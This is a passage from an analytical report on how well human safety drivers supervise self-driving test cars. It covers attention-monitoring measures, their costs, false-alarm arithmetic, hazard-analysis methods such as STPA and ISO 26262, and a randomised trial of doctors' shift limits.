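That estimate of q depends a lot on which contacts are included. In 13 of the 19, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and a supervisor can't do much about that. Excluding the hits from behind, both real and simulated, lowers q to between 16 and 19 per cent. Among the seven contacts serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, the operators prevented or softened five. In one of the other two, a speeding driver hit the car from behind, and in the other, a driver ran a red light.

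These are probably the best public figures on how well professional safety drivers do their job, and the drivers did better than the experiments might suggest. At 25 miles per hour, one contact per 133,000 miles means one in more than two and a half years of full-time work, yet the operators prevented most of the contacts they plausibly could have. Schwall and colleagues expected operators to be better at preventing contacts than ordinary drivers, because operators have good driving records and special training, don't have to steer or navigate, and work under strict phone rules and continual checks for drowsiness.

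But nearly all the contacts, real and simulated, involved a mistake by another road user. An operator can see a lorry rolling through a stop sign, and would react to it in any car. Waymo's figures contain very little evidence about the different task of noticing that the software has misjudged a pedestrian who is behaving normally.

The simulation has weaknesses too. It gives a single response for each road user, but a real person might have reacted faster or been looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements they classed as harmless might have led to a crash. Waymo's models are proprietary, so the results are hard for outsiders to check. The totals also don't give a value for μ, although the operator had taken over before two of the real contacts, and the outcome was somewhat worse when simulated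 without the takeover.

There were no contacts likely to cause severe injuries in the 6.1 million miles, but the true rate could still be as high as about one per 2 million miles. The rate of 3.1 real contacts per million supervised miles isn't comparable with the figure of 2 for human drivers, because Waymo counted even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, while the federal road safety agency has estimated that drivers don't report 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property.

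### Planting faults

Researchers can estimate q for silent failures by causing them deliberately. Victor and colleagues did this on a test track, and their crash rate gives a q of 0.28 for an obstacle that the car ignored after half an hour of good driving. With this method, researchers don't have to guess what would otherwise have happened, and they can stage as many failures as they can afford.

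Planting faults changes what the researcher is trying to measure. A safety driver who meets a planted fault every week will expect failures more than one who meets a real failure every two years, so her q will look too low. Planted faults also tend to be ones that engineers have already thought of, and she may be worse at catching the others. However, the lack of real danger on a test track can make q look too high.

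In a simulator, researchers can stage dangerous failures safely. Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* describes tests in which 40 people had to take over when the automation failed. The tests measured their response times and how far the car drifted from the centre of its lane. However, Francesca Favarò, who led the project, described the task as responding to the car's request for control, so the results don't give a q for silent failures.

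### How quickly safety drivers respond

California's early disengagement reports also gave reaction times, which averaged 0.85 seconds in the data that Banerjee and colleagues used. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found a range of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds across three analyses, including theirs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three used the manufacturers' reports to California. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Dinges (2019) compared the times with those for people braking in ordinary vehicles and found that safety drivers were faster than car drivers, who averaged 1.13 seconds, but slower than motorcyclists, who averaged 0.60.

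These reaction times don't show that safety drivers react faster than ordinary drivers. Under California's definition, reaction time began when the car alerted the driver, so the figures exclude failures that triggered no alert. The manufacturers also measured the times themselves, without a common format. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspected was an error.

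Banerjee and colleagues also found that reaction times grew as the cars accumulated miles, and concluded that drivers become less alert as the system improves. This is the closest to a direct test of Koopman and Osyk's idea on real safety drivers. But the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for only about 4 per cent and 1 per cent of the variation in reaction times. Changes in the drivers, the routes or the kinds of failure could easily produce an effect that small.

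*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) looked at attention instead of reaction time. Seven people acted as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney, while a camera recorded which way they were facing. At a busy junction, the researchers compared this with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. They classed attention as low in 10 of the 25 cases and observed that it declined as people got used to the car.

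The 10 out of 25 came from an algorithm that sorts cases into two groups by similarity. It would have produced a "low" group even if everyone had been fairly attentive, so the figure is not an estimate of how often safety drivers are inattentive. The study also did not test whether the people in that group would have missed a failure.

Better data on real safety drivers would have to come from the companies, which have the cabin video and software logs and can replay each takeover. California no longer collects even the reaction times, and the published analyses of them stop at 2017.

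## Measures to keep the human attentive, and what each costs

A company that can't measure q, the share of dangerous failures its safety drivers miss, can still try to lower it. Each measure addresses one or two causes of lost attention, such as wandering eyes, tiredness or growing trust in the automation, and does little about the rest. Each also has a drawback, such as higher wage bills, fewer test miles or new risks.

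### Hands on the wheel

Many Level 2 cars require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A driver already holding the wheel has less far to move her hands in an emergency and less opportunity to use a phone. Cars commonly check for hands on the wheel with a torque sensor, which detects the small turning forces a hand exerts.

Drivers often ignore the rule to keep their hands on the wheel. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes Ian Reagan's month-long trial of Volvo's Level 2 system. Once drivers had got used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

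In a further trial, Reagan and colleagues lent Volvos to 29 people for four weeks each. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that these drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off, although every version of the system required hands on the wheel. The group with the newest attention reminders was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it drove with the system on. But the researchers had also picked people for that group who drove a lot on highways, so the trial can't show whether the new reminders helped.

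Obeying the hands-on-wheel rule may not help much either. In Pipkorn's test-track experiment, a third of the supervising drivers crashed, and drivers with their hands on the wheel steered no earlier than those without. She cautioned that the rule might still help in other kinds of conflict or against distraction. It seems likely to help when the car swerves suddenly, since the driver knows at once that something is wrong and only has to hold the wheel.

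The torque sensor costs little, but the rule may falsely reassure the company or the regulator. The sensor can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, or even whether the force comes from a person. Koopman describes drivers who defeat it with objects they have at hand or with devices made to do so.

### Cameras and escalating warnings

Most cars that check for attention start with a gentle reminder and give stronger warnings if the driver does not respond. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people adapt to these warnings. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, the car relied on a torque sensor to detect the driver's hands on the wheel. If it detected no hands, the car showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added louder and more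 urgent alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of partial automation for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and 12 of the lockouts involved the same driver.

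From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before a reminder came. The counts alone don't establish this, since they could also result from drivers relaxing their grip and learning how to respond to reminders. But they also looked away more, did more unrelated things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. As the month went on, they took their hands off again sooner after the reminder stopped.

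Mueller concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to ensure the change makes drivers more attentive. The effect on safety is hard to judge. IIHS points out that a long lapse is more dangerous than a short one, so breaking up lapses should help, but lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

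A camera pointed at the driver's face is harder to fool by nudging the wheel. It can still register a driver looking at a phone held above the steering wheel as watching the road, and Koopman notes that some drivers wear sunglasses to hide their eyes. Carmakers also make their systems too lenient, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Many of the cars it covers did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road, or gave reminders that were too late or too weak.

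Even a perfect gaze camera would not prevent every collision. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28 per cent still hit the obstacle. The attention score from Gerling Konrad and colleagues is a closer measure of what the driver notices, because it also accounts for the objects the car has detected nearby. A driver who never turns towards a pedestrian at the kerb would get a low score, even if she was facing forwards.

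The car can check whether a safety driver looked at the objects it detected, but not whether she looked at the ones it missed, which she is there to notice. The researchers also counted only objects within 15 metres ahead of the car, a distance it covers in 1.3 seconds at 25 miles per hour.

Koopman wants monitoring to become attention management. The car would help the driver stay attentive and would not drive itself if she did not. It would drive more cautiously while she recovered her attention, and stop somewhere safe if she failed to respond. This would be an improvement for ordinary owners. In a prototype, it adds a risk, because the car would make the stop by itself, using software that nobody has yet shown to be safe, when its supervisor is known to be inattentive. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also cautions that the monitoring system should be mature technology, not another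 experimental system being tested on the road.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitoring system prompts the driver to look at the road. Designing one that also warns her of the hazard itself is difficult because hazards are rare.

Suppose a warning system checks the road every ten seconds, and a hazard that needs the driver is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, or about once in 28 hours of driving. The system detects 99 per cent of hazards and wrongly gives a warning in 1 per cent of the checks with no hazard. In 10,000 checks, it gives:

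true warnings = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false warnings = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 1 warning in 100 is true. The driver gets a warning roughly every 17 minutes, and she drives for more than a day in total between the ones that matter. In general, if p is the probability of a hazard, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of warnings that are true = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent would barely change the share of warnings that are true. To raise that share to half, the designer has to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

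People respond less often to alarms that are less reliable. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted people working on a task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most people responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true. If that pattern held when only 1 per cent were true, a driver would ignore 99 warnings in 100, very probably including the real one. That figure is not a reliable prediction, because 1 per cent is far outside the range tested and the response also depends on how disruptive it is. A driver might glance up at every beep for months, but she would not brake hard every 17 minutes for false alarms.

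Unlike a driver, an automatic brake cannot judge which warnings to ignore. If it fires on every warning, the car makes 100 emergency stops for each hazard, and some of those will cause rear-end collisions. Designers therefore require stronger evidence before the system brakes, or delay the braking, as Uber did by suppressing it for one second. In the standard signal detection model, cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 with the same sensors makes nearly half the warnings true, but the system then misses 18 hazards in 100 instead of one.

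Warnings about the driver's inattention are more often correct than warnings about hazards on the road, because inattention is more common. If she looks away for too long in 5 per cent of the checks, a system with the original accuracy would be right in 84 per cent of its warnings. But her inattention rarely coincides with a hazard, so she may still conclude that ignoring the warnings does no harm.

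Owners seem to tolerate a fair number of false alarms from systems that monitor their attention. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports an online survey of nearly 3,500 people whose cars had a camera that monitors drivers for distraction and drowsiness, whether or not automation is on. Most had received false alarms, but 87 per cent kept the system on for most or all of their drives, and 64 per cent of its users thought it made them safer. The few who switched it off in their settings complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent.

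Some of the alarms that drivers called false may have been correct. Many drivers reported one while changing lanes, probably because they had looked sideways without indicating, and others reported one while adjusting the radio or navigation. The survey measured opinions, not crashes, and people who believe a system makes them safer can be wrong. But it suggests that drivers can tolerate a camera. To make alerts less annoying, IIHS suggests starting with a vibration and adding sound only if signs of distraction continue or the danger is clear.

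### Breaks and shift limits

Breaks directly address the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's clock experiments, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed about as accurate as they were at the start.

The industry's baseline of 15 minutes' rest after two hours allows much less rest than Mackworth's schedule because it costs less. The 15-minute break takes up 11 per cent of the combined time, while rest under Mackworth's schedule would take up half the shift. The consortium notes in its guidance that US labour rules require employers to count short breaks as working hours. A company could put two qualified drivers in the car and have them swap every half hour, which would also provide a second observer. But the consortium wants a crew to repeat its pre-trip checks and briefing whenever the crew changes, so half-hour turns would be impractical if swapping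 seats counted as a change.

The consortium also advises companies to set separate limits on the hours a driver spends supervising, driving manually and working outside the car. It recommends adjusting breaks to how much rest she has had since her last shift, and letting her stop whenever she is losing focus. Letting her stop only helps if she notices her own lapses, and she may be reluctant to report them if her employer counts miles.

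A break rests the driver but doesn't change how much they trust the car to drive safely. The Tempe crash happened well before even a strict two-hour limit would have required a break.

### A second person in the car

Adding a second person seems to greatly reduce the number of missed failures. Suppose each person misses 20 failures in 100. If their misses are independent, the second person misses a fifth of the 20 that the first missed, so both miss only 4 in 100.

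Two people's misses are unlikely to be independent when they share a car. They see the same dark road through the same windscreen, have sat through the same uneventful laps, and may be having the same conversation. Suppose that in 50 of the 100 failures, whatever makes one of them miss makes the other miss too. They both miss 10 of those 50. In the other 50, each misses 10 independently, and they both miss 2. The total is 12, three times the 4 expected if all their misses were independent.

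If s is the share of failures in which they miss together or not at all:

both miss = sq + (1 − s)q²

Each person may also watch less carefully because the other is there. The last column of this table assumes this raises each person's miss rate from 20 to 30 per cent.

| Failures with a shared cause | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 9% |
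| Half | 12% | 19.5% |
| All | 20% | 30% |

If half the causes are shared and the two people rely on each other a little, they do no better than one person who knows she is alone. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but there is evidence that a partner can add less than expected. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated flight, where an automated aid was supposed to flag problems. When the aid failed to flag a problem, pairs were as likely to miss it as people working alone. Training people about the tendency to over-rely on the aid made them less likely to follow its wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to flag.

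The experiment used a cockpit simulation, so its results may not apply to a test car. It also did not measure whether a colleague's presence deters deliberate inattention. It is difficult to watch television for half an hour next to someone whose job is to see that the car is safe, so a second person is probably more effective against long, deliberate lapses than against brief ones. The second person is also badly placed to help in the last moments. In the earlier example at 45 mph, the driver had 1.9 seconds to act. If the second person needs one second to recognise the problem and shout, the driver has 0.9 seconds to respond.

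Giving the two people different tasks should reduce the causes of inattention they share. One could watch the road while the other watches a display of what the software has detected and says what it has missed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends dividing the work clearly and leaving both people free to raise any concern. It also recommends limiting conversation to safe operation and barring the second person from using personal devices while the car drives itself.

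The obvious cost of a second person is another salary. Uber saved that salary in 2017 by switching to one person per car, then went back to two after the crash. The arithmetic gives no reason to drop the second person after early testing, as the consortium's guidance allows. As the car improves and the share of failures the driver misses (q) rises, a colleague who misses different failures catches more of every hundred that remain.

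### Planted failures

If people miss events because they are rare, one remedy is to make them more frequent. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a fictitious gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Once the screener has responded or let the bag through, the software displays a message that the threat was false and records the result. The screener sees more threats than passengers carry, and learns of misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

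In a 2007 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets without feedback missed fewer of them after short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback. If safety drivers respond the same way, a company could get some of this benefit on the road by staging a burst of failures on a closed track before a shift.

Planting failures on the road is far more dangerous than planting fictitious guns in X-ray images, where a miss puts nobody at risk. If a car is deliberately prevented from braking for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is in danger until someone brakes, and any automatic backstop would depend on the prototype having detected the pedestrian. This is presumably why the consortium rules out fault-injection evaluations on public roads. It allows simulators for the riskier scenarios and recommends random, frequent attention exercises that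 teach drivers to notice when their minds have wandered.

In a car that needs help once in 3,200 hours, like the one Google reported, a driver who met one planted failure a week would see 80 of them for every real one. She would become good at recognising planted failures. She might also start braking whenever the car hesitated, which would raise μ, the rate of crashes that supervisors cause. A single planted failure may not be enough, since an earlier lane drift did not reliably protect the drivers whom Victor and colleagues tested.

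### Periods of manual driving

Another way to interrupt growing trust is to give the task back to the human for a while. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a cockpit simulation like the one in Parasuraman's earlier experiments. For the first 40 minutes, a program monitored the gauges, and people caught few of its failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the program took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

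This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers counted the failures people caught, not just where they looked. But the participants had two other tasks to do, while a safety driver has only one task. Ten minutes of steering might restore her awareness of the road without reminding her that the software can fail.

Manual driving also has its own crash rate, so the measure can backfire. Suppose the driver takes over for ten minutes in every hour, and this lowers her q by a quarter for the rest of the time. Human drivers crash about twice per million miles. With a dangerous failure rate λ of 10 and a q of 0.2, the supervised crash rate is 2.0 without manual periods. With them it is:

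(5/6 × 10 × 0.15) + (1/6 × 2) = 1.58

For a better car, with a λ of 1 and a q of 0.5, the same schedule raises the crash rate from 0.5 to 0.65, because the human is now the more dangerous driver. In both cases, the company loses a sixth of its test miles, and each extra handover is a chance to misunderstand who is in control.

Some cars sold to the public have a milder version that lets the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, and owners who like to steer may choose these cars. Shared steering would also be a poor fit for a test programme, because engineers need to know where the car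 would have gone without help.

### Cues before a takeover

In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) tested whether vibrations could keep people informed while they did something else. Participants played the video game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car, and some of them felt vibration patterns that stood for five road and traffic situations. Pandey chose touch because the game already occupied their eyes and possibly their ears. He used only touch so that people would not mistake the cues for a takeover request, which is likely to combine several senses.

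People who received the vibration cues answered more questions about the traffic situation correctly than people who did not, and both groups seemed to do about equally well at the game. Those who received the cues did not find them disruptive, but they looked up at the road fewer times.

That might be a fair exchange in a car that can handle the road by itself, but it would be a bad one for a safety driver. The car can only send cues about what it has detected, so the road would feel quiet precisely when the software had missed something. The higher scores may also overstate what people understood, because someone who has learned what a vibration stands for can answer some questions without picturing the traffic. The measured outcomes were answers, glances, game scores and satisfaction, which don't show whether anyone would have taken over better.

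Li, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Development of Situational Awareness Enhancing System for Manual Takeover of AV* that checks on hands and gaze don't fully solve the loss of awareness, and that cars should prompt drivers about current conditions. Their experiment measured which distances between vehicles people found comfortable, so it offers little support for any particular prompt.

A more useful cue for a safety driver might be a buzz when the software is unsure what an object is. In Tempe, the software began changing its classification of Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. A buzz at that point would have given Vasquez about 25 times as much warning as the alarm did. Whether it would have helped depends on how often the software also reclassified harmless objects. If that happened every few minutes, she would probably have learned to ignore the buzz.

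### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they help a supervisor catch more failures. This is a stricter test than whether they make the supervisor look at the road more often.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods of manual control | Cockpit simulation | People caught more automation failures afterwards | Lost test miles, extra handovers |
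| Frequent breaks | Clock-watching experiments | Observers roughly kept their early accuracy | Paid rest or more staff |
| Planted failures | Image searches, one test-track experiment | Fewer missed targets in searches, no reliable protection in cars | Danger on public roads, early braking |
| Real-time attention warnings | Test tracks and public roads | Drivers responded quickly, but many with their eyes on the road still crashed | False alarms, drivers who learn the timing |
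| Vibration cues | One driving simulator | Better answers, fewer looks at the road | Dependence on what the car detects |
| Second person | Simulated flight | Pairs missed as many problems as individuals | A second salary |
| Hands-on-wheel rule | Test track | No fewer crashes | False reassurance |

A company choosing what to install first would rank these measures differently. Attention warnings rank only fourth because keeping a driver's eyes on the road doesn't guarantee that she will act. But a driver who is looking at a phone will almost certainly miss a silent failure, and a camera can detect the phone use within seconds. The second person also ranks low, because nobody has run the relevant trial with safety drivers and the simulated flight is a poor substitute.

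A torque sensor, a cabin camera with no alarm, the attention score from Gerling Konrad and colleagues, and a tally of missed drills only record a lack of attention. They don't change what the driver does next unless someone or something responds to the data. Recording can still deter inattention in drivers who expect a supervisor to watch the video, and it can show a company which drivers, routes or hours are worst. The consortium accepts a review of the footage in place of real-time warnings, but feedback from that review can only reach the driver after the trip.

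## Finding the conflict before a rule is adopted

A regulator can look for weaknesses in a rule before adopting it, whereas Uber learned how its test programme could fail from a pedestrian's death. Suppose a city proposes that a licensed person must sit within reach of the controls whenever a self-driving car is on a public road. Minneapolis has an ordinance of this form. An inspector can enforce such a rule by looking through the car window, but the rule requires only presence, so a person asleep in the seat complies.

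### Working backwards from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm, including when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

The analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the city's rule, the losses might be death or injury, damaged property, and the conviction of the person in the seat for a crash she could not have prevented. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Two hazards are enough here. The car could get too close to a person or object, or it could brake too abruptly for the traffic behind to avoid it. Driver distraction doesn't count as a hazard because it is only one possible cause of these states.

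Analysts reverse a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people". Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint this early, because analysts may then overlook better ones. The city made this mistake when it required a person in a seat without stating what she must achieve.

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The city regulates the company, and the company instructs the person in the seat and configures the software. Both the person and the software can brake the car. To find missing feedback, the analyst lists each controller's duties and the information needed to carry them out.

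| Duty of the person in the seat | What she needs to know | Feedback available to her |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the car alone when it is driving safely | That the software has detected the hazard and will brake in time | None until the car slows |
| Brake when the software will not | That the software has missed or misjudged the hazard | The car's failure to slow |
| Drive when the automation is off | Whether she or the software is in control | Whatever display the company provides |

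The city gets even less feedback, because under its rule it learns only whether someone was in the seat. The diagram also shows that two controllers share one set of brakes. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel may make wrong assumptions about what the other will do, as the drivers in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues seem to have done.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas claim there are no others.

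| How the command is unsafe | Example for the person in the seat |
|---|---|
| Not given | She does not brake when the car is closing on a cyclist and the software is not braking |
| Given | She brakes hard with a vehicle close behind, when the software is already slowing for the cyclist |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | She brakes after the last point from which the car could stop |
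| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She releases the brake while the cyclist is still in the car's path |

In the formula λq + μ, needless braking adds to μ and the other three add to q. The company can also take unsafe control actions, such as switching off automatic emergency braking while the software drives. Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts remove an entry because another safeguard exists, so having a driver on board would not have justified Uber in removing this one.

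The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. Every controller acts on a process model, and the safety driver's is her mental picture of the road and the car. That picture can be wrong because information was false, late or missing, or because she misread it. She might glance at a tablet for four seconds as a cyclist leaves the kerb, and look back still believing the lane ahead is empty. Or she might see the cyclist but assume from the car's steady speed that it has planned a way around.

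Her judgement of when to brake can also get worse over time. In her first week, she might brake if the car has not slowed by the time it is 60 metres from an obstacle. After months of uneventful driving, she might wait until it is 40 metres away. At 45 mph the car needs 29 metres to stop, so she would have about half a second to get her foot to the pedal.

A correct command can also fail to reach the car, for instance because the pedal is too far away. The words "within reach of the controls" address only this cause.

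STPA can't show how likely any of this is. It is a worst-case method, so it produces the same table whether a supervisor misses one failure in a hundred or half of them. The results also depend on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Grading a hazard by how many drivers could avert it

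Carmakers do estimate how well people would respond. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard for its severity, for how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and for controllability, the share of drivers or other road users who could avoid the harm. The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, with D demanding the most rigorous development. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, the levels are:

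| Controllability | Share of people who could avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) pointed out in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that the rating assumes a competent driver is available to react. Engineers expect that driver, for example, to press hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails and to keep control after a tyre bursts. They were concerned about fully autonomous cars, in which software has to do all these jobs, often without its developers having a list of them.

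The assumption can be wrong even when someone is in the driver's seat. Suppose the software's braking command fails to reach the brakes. If 99 per cent of people who were already driving could brake in time, an engineer would rate the fault C1. But the person in the seat is supervising, and in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, only 72 per cent of supervising drivers avoided the obstacle. At that rate the fault would be C3, which would raise the required integrity level from B to D. The experiment tested a limit of the car's design, not a fault, but the drivers also had to notice that the car was not responding.

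An engineer who used the C1 rating would therefore build a less rigorous braking system because a human was there to compensate. Uber made a similar trade-off when it left emergency braking to the safety driver, and the city's rule could encourage others to do the same by guaranteeing that someone is always in the seat.

According to *Controllability and Driving Automation*, an engineer who can't count on human intervention must either treat the hazard as uncontrollable, which leads to stringent requirements, or classify the risk another way and depart from the standard. The first option seems right for a prototype with a safety driver, at least until the company has tested its own drivers.

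To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of drivers could cope, such a test would need 29 drivers, all succeeding. To show with the same confidence that at least 99 per cent could cope, it would need 299, again all succeeding. Engineers often have less evidence than this. The University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) describes them as making subjective assessments of the risk.

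### When inattention counts as misuse

Software that fails to recognise a pedestrian may have no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term, because it is working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards and foreseeable misuse of a system.

In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, explain the standard's distinction between direct and indirect misuse. In direct misuse, the driver's action can itself trigger the hazard, for example by using a motorway system in a city, where it doesn't detect pedestrians. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or more harmful once it occurs. Their example is a driver who isn't paying attention when the car requires it.

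A company that follows ISO 21448 therefore can't dismiss inattention as the driver's fault. It has to work out what the car will do when she isn't watching, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Applied to the city's rule, this analysis would quickly expose the missing requirement, because inattention is the obvious form of misuse when the driver only has to be in the seat.

The standard excludes abuse, however, which van der Ploeg and colleagues define as the use of a vehicle by a driver incapable of driving if needed. They explain that abuse is too unpredictable for accurate statistics. It isn't obvious whether a safety driver watching television counts as misuse or abuse. Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban in under a year, so the behaviour was predictable enough to count as misuse, though the company could have called it abuse and left it out of the analysis.

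Some errors would occur even if everyone followed the rules. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe road studies in which Tesla drivers thought the car was steering when it was not. In one, by Banks and colleagues (2018), this confusion was common even though the drivers were alert and wanted to stay in control, so an attention camera would not have detected the problem.

Carmakers can look for misuse before a system is finished. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW, presents a method for studying how drivers behave with a simulated hands-free system on real roads. No test will reveal every form of misuse, though, and ISO 21448 doesn't fix how much risk may remain. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) note that what counts as unreasonable risk depends on how much risk the organisation is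 willing to accept.

### Three claims the company would have to support

The city could instead require a company to argue, with evidence, that its supervisors make testing safe. Koopman and Osyk proposed that a credible safety case for road testing should include three claims:

- The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
- She manages the failures adequately.
- The car's failures are of a kind that people can supervise effectively.

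A safety driver's presence in the seat is very weak evidence that she is alert. Better evidence would be a record of where drivers looked, hour by hour, and how quickly they responded to staged failures on a closed track. Her driving licence is limited evidence that she can manage failures, because it shows that she can drive but not that she can tell in time when she needs to take over from this particular car.

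The claim about the kind of failure is the most unusual because it can rule out a car, such as one prone to sudden swerves, however good the supervisor is. A company could also meet this condition in January and fail it in June because its engineers had fixed all the failures that people notice easily, and no rule about the person in the seat would reveal the change.

The safety case therefore has to change with the car. Wagner and Carlan propose attaching a measurable indicator to each claim, so that the company knows when the claim may no longer be true. For alertness, the indicator could be the share of staged failures that drivers miss in monthly track exercises. If it rose above an agreed limit, the company would suspend testing until it knew why.

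A safety case can make a company's argument easier to examine, but it can't make up for missing data. The company that writes the case and chooses the evidence also wants to keep testing. A regulator without access to the cabin video and software logs would struggle to dispute the company's claims about the safety driver's alertness.

### Who gains and who pays

Engineers use these methods to make a given car safer. A regulator also has to ask whether the rule creates risks elsewhere. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed a framework for this, often called risk-risk analysis, in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). The analyst identifies the target risk, which the rule is meant to reduce, and then looks for countervailing risks and the people who bear them.

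The target risk here is that the software fails and injures someone in or near the car. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind as the target risk and whether they affect the same people.

| Possible countervailing risk of the city's rule | Who bears it | Graham and Wiener's term |
|---|---|---|
| A collision because the company relied on the person and dropped automatic braking | People near the car | Risk offset (same risk, same people) |
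| Assault by the person in the seat | Passengers | Risk substitution (different risk, same people) |
| A rear-end collision after needless braking | People in the car behind | Risk transfer (same risk, different people) |
| Crashes by human drivers while the rule delays a safer car | Future road users | Risk transfer |
| Prosecution for a crash she could not have prevented | The person in the seat | Risk transformation (different risk, different people) |

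The analyst then compares how likely and how severe each risk is, how many people it affects, how certain the evidence is, and when the harm would occur. Graham and Wiener also recommend looking for options that reduce the target risk without increasing the others. For example, the city could require a person in the seat but forbid companies to switch off automatic emergency braking. That would remove the risk in the table's first row, and the main burden would fall on the engineers who have to make the two systems work together.

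Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that analysts who look for side effects tend to find the harmful ones and neglect the incidental benefits of regulation, so the method favours less regulation. Their criticism applies to the table above, which doesn't mention that a person on board could move a stalled car out of the way of a fire engine or help an injured passenger. Analysts should search as hard for such benefits as for harms.

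The framework doesn't supply any of the probabilities either, and a plausible estimate can be badly wrong.

### A safety rule that researchers tested at random

Hospitals have tested a rule that shortens shifts to keep tired doctors from making mistakes. In the United States, resident physicians (doctors in training) have traditionally worked some shifts of 24 hours or more. In an earlier trial led by Christopher Landrigan, interns in intensive care made 36 per cent more serious errors on such a schedule than on one with shorter shifts, so there was good reason to expect that the rule would make patients safer.

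Landrigan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in the ROSTERS trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Six paediatric intensive care units each used two schedules in random order, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one that limited shifts to 16 hours. The researchers counted serious medical errors by observing the doctors and reviewing patients' charts.

The shorter shifts did reduce fatigue. Residents slept about four hours more a week and had fewer lapses on tests of attention. But they made serious errors more often, at a rate of 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. The researchers estimated that the rate was 53 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 72 per cent). This is more than the 23 per cent difference between the raw rates, presumably because their statistical model adjusted for differences between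 the hospitals.

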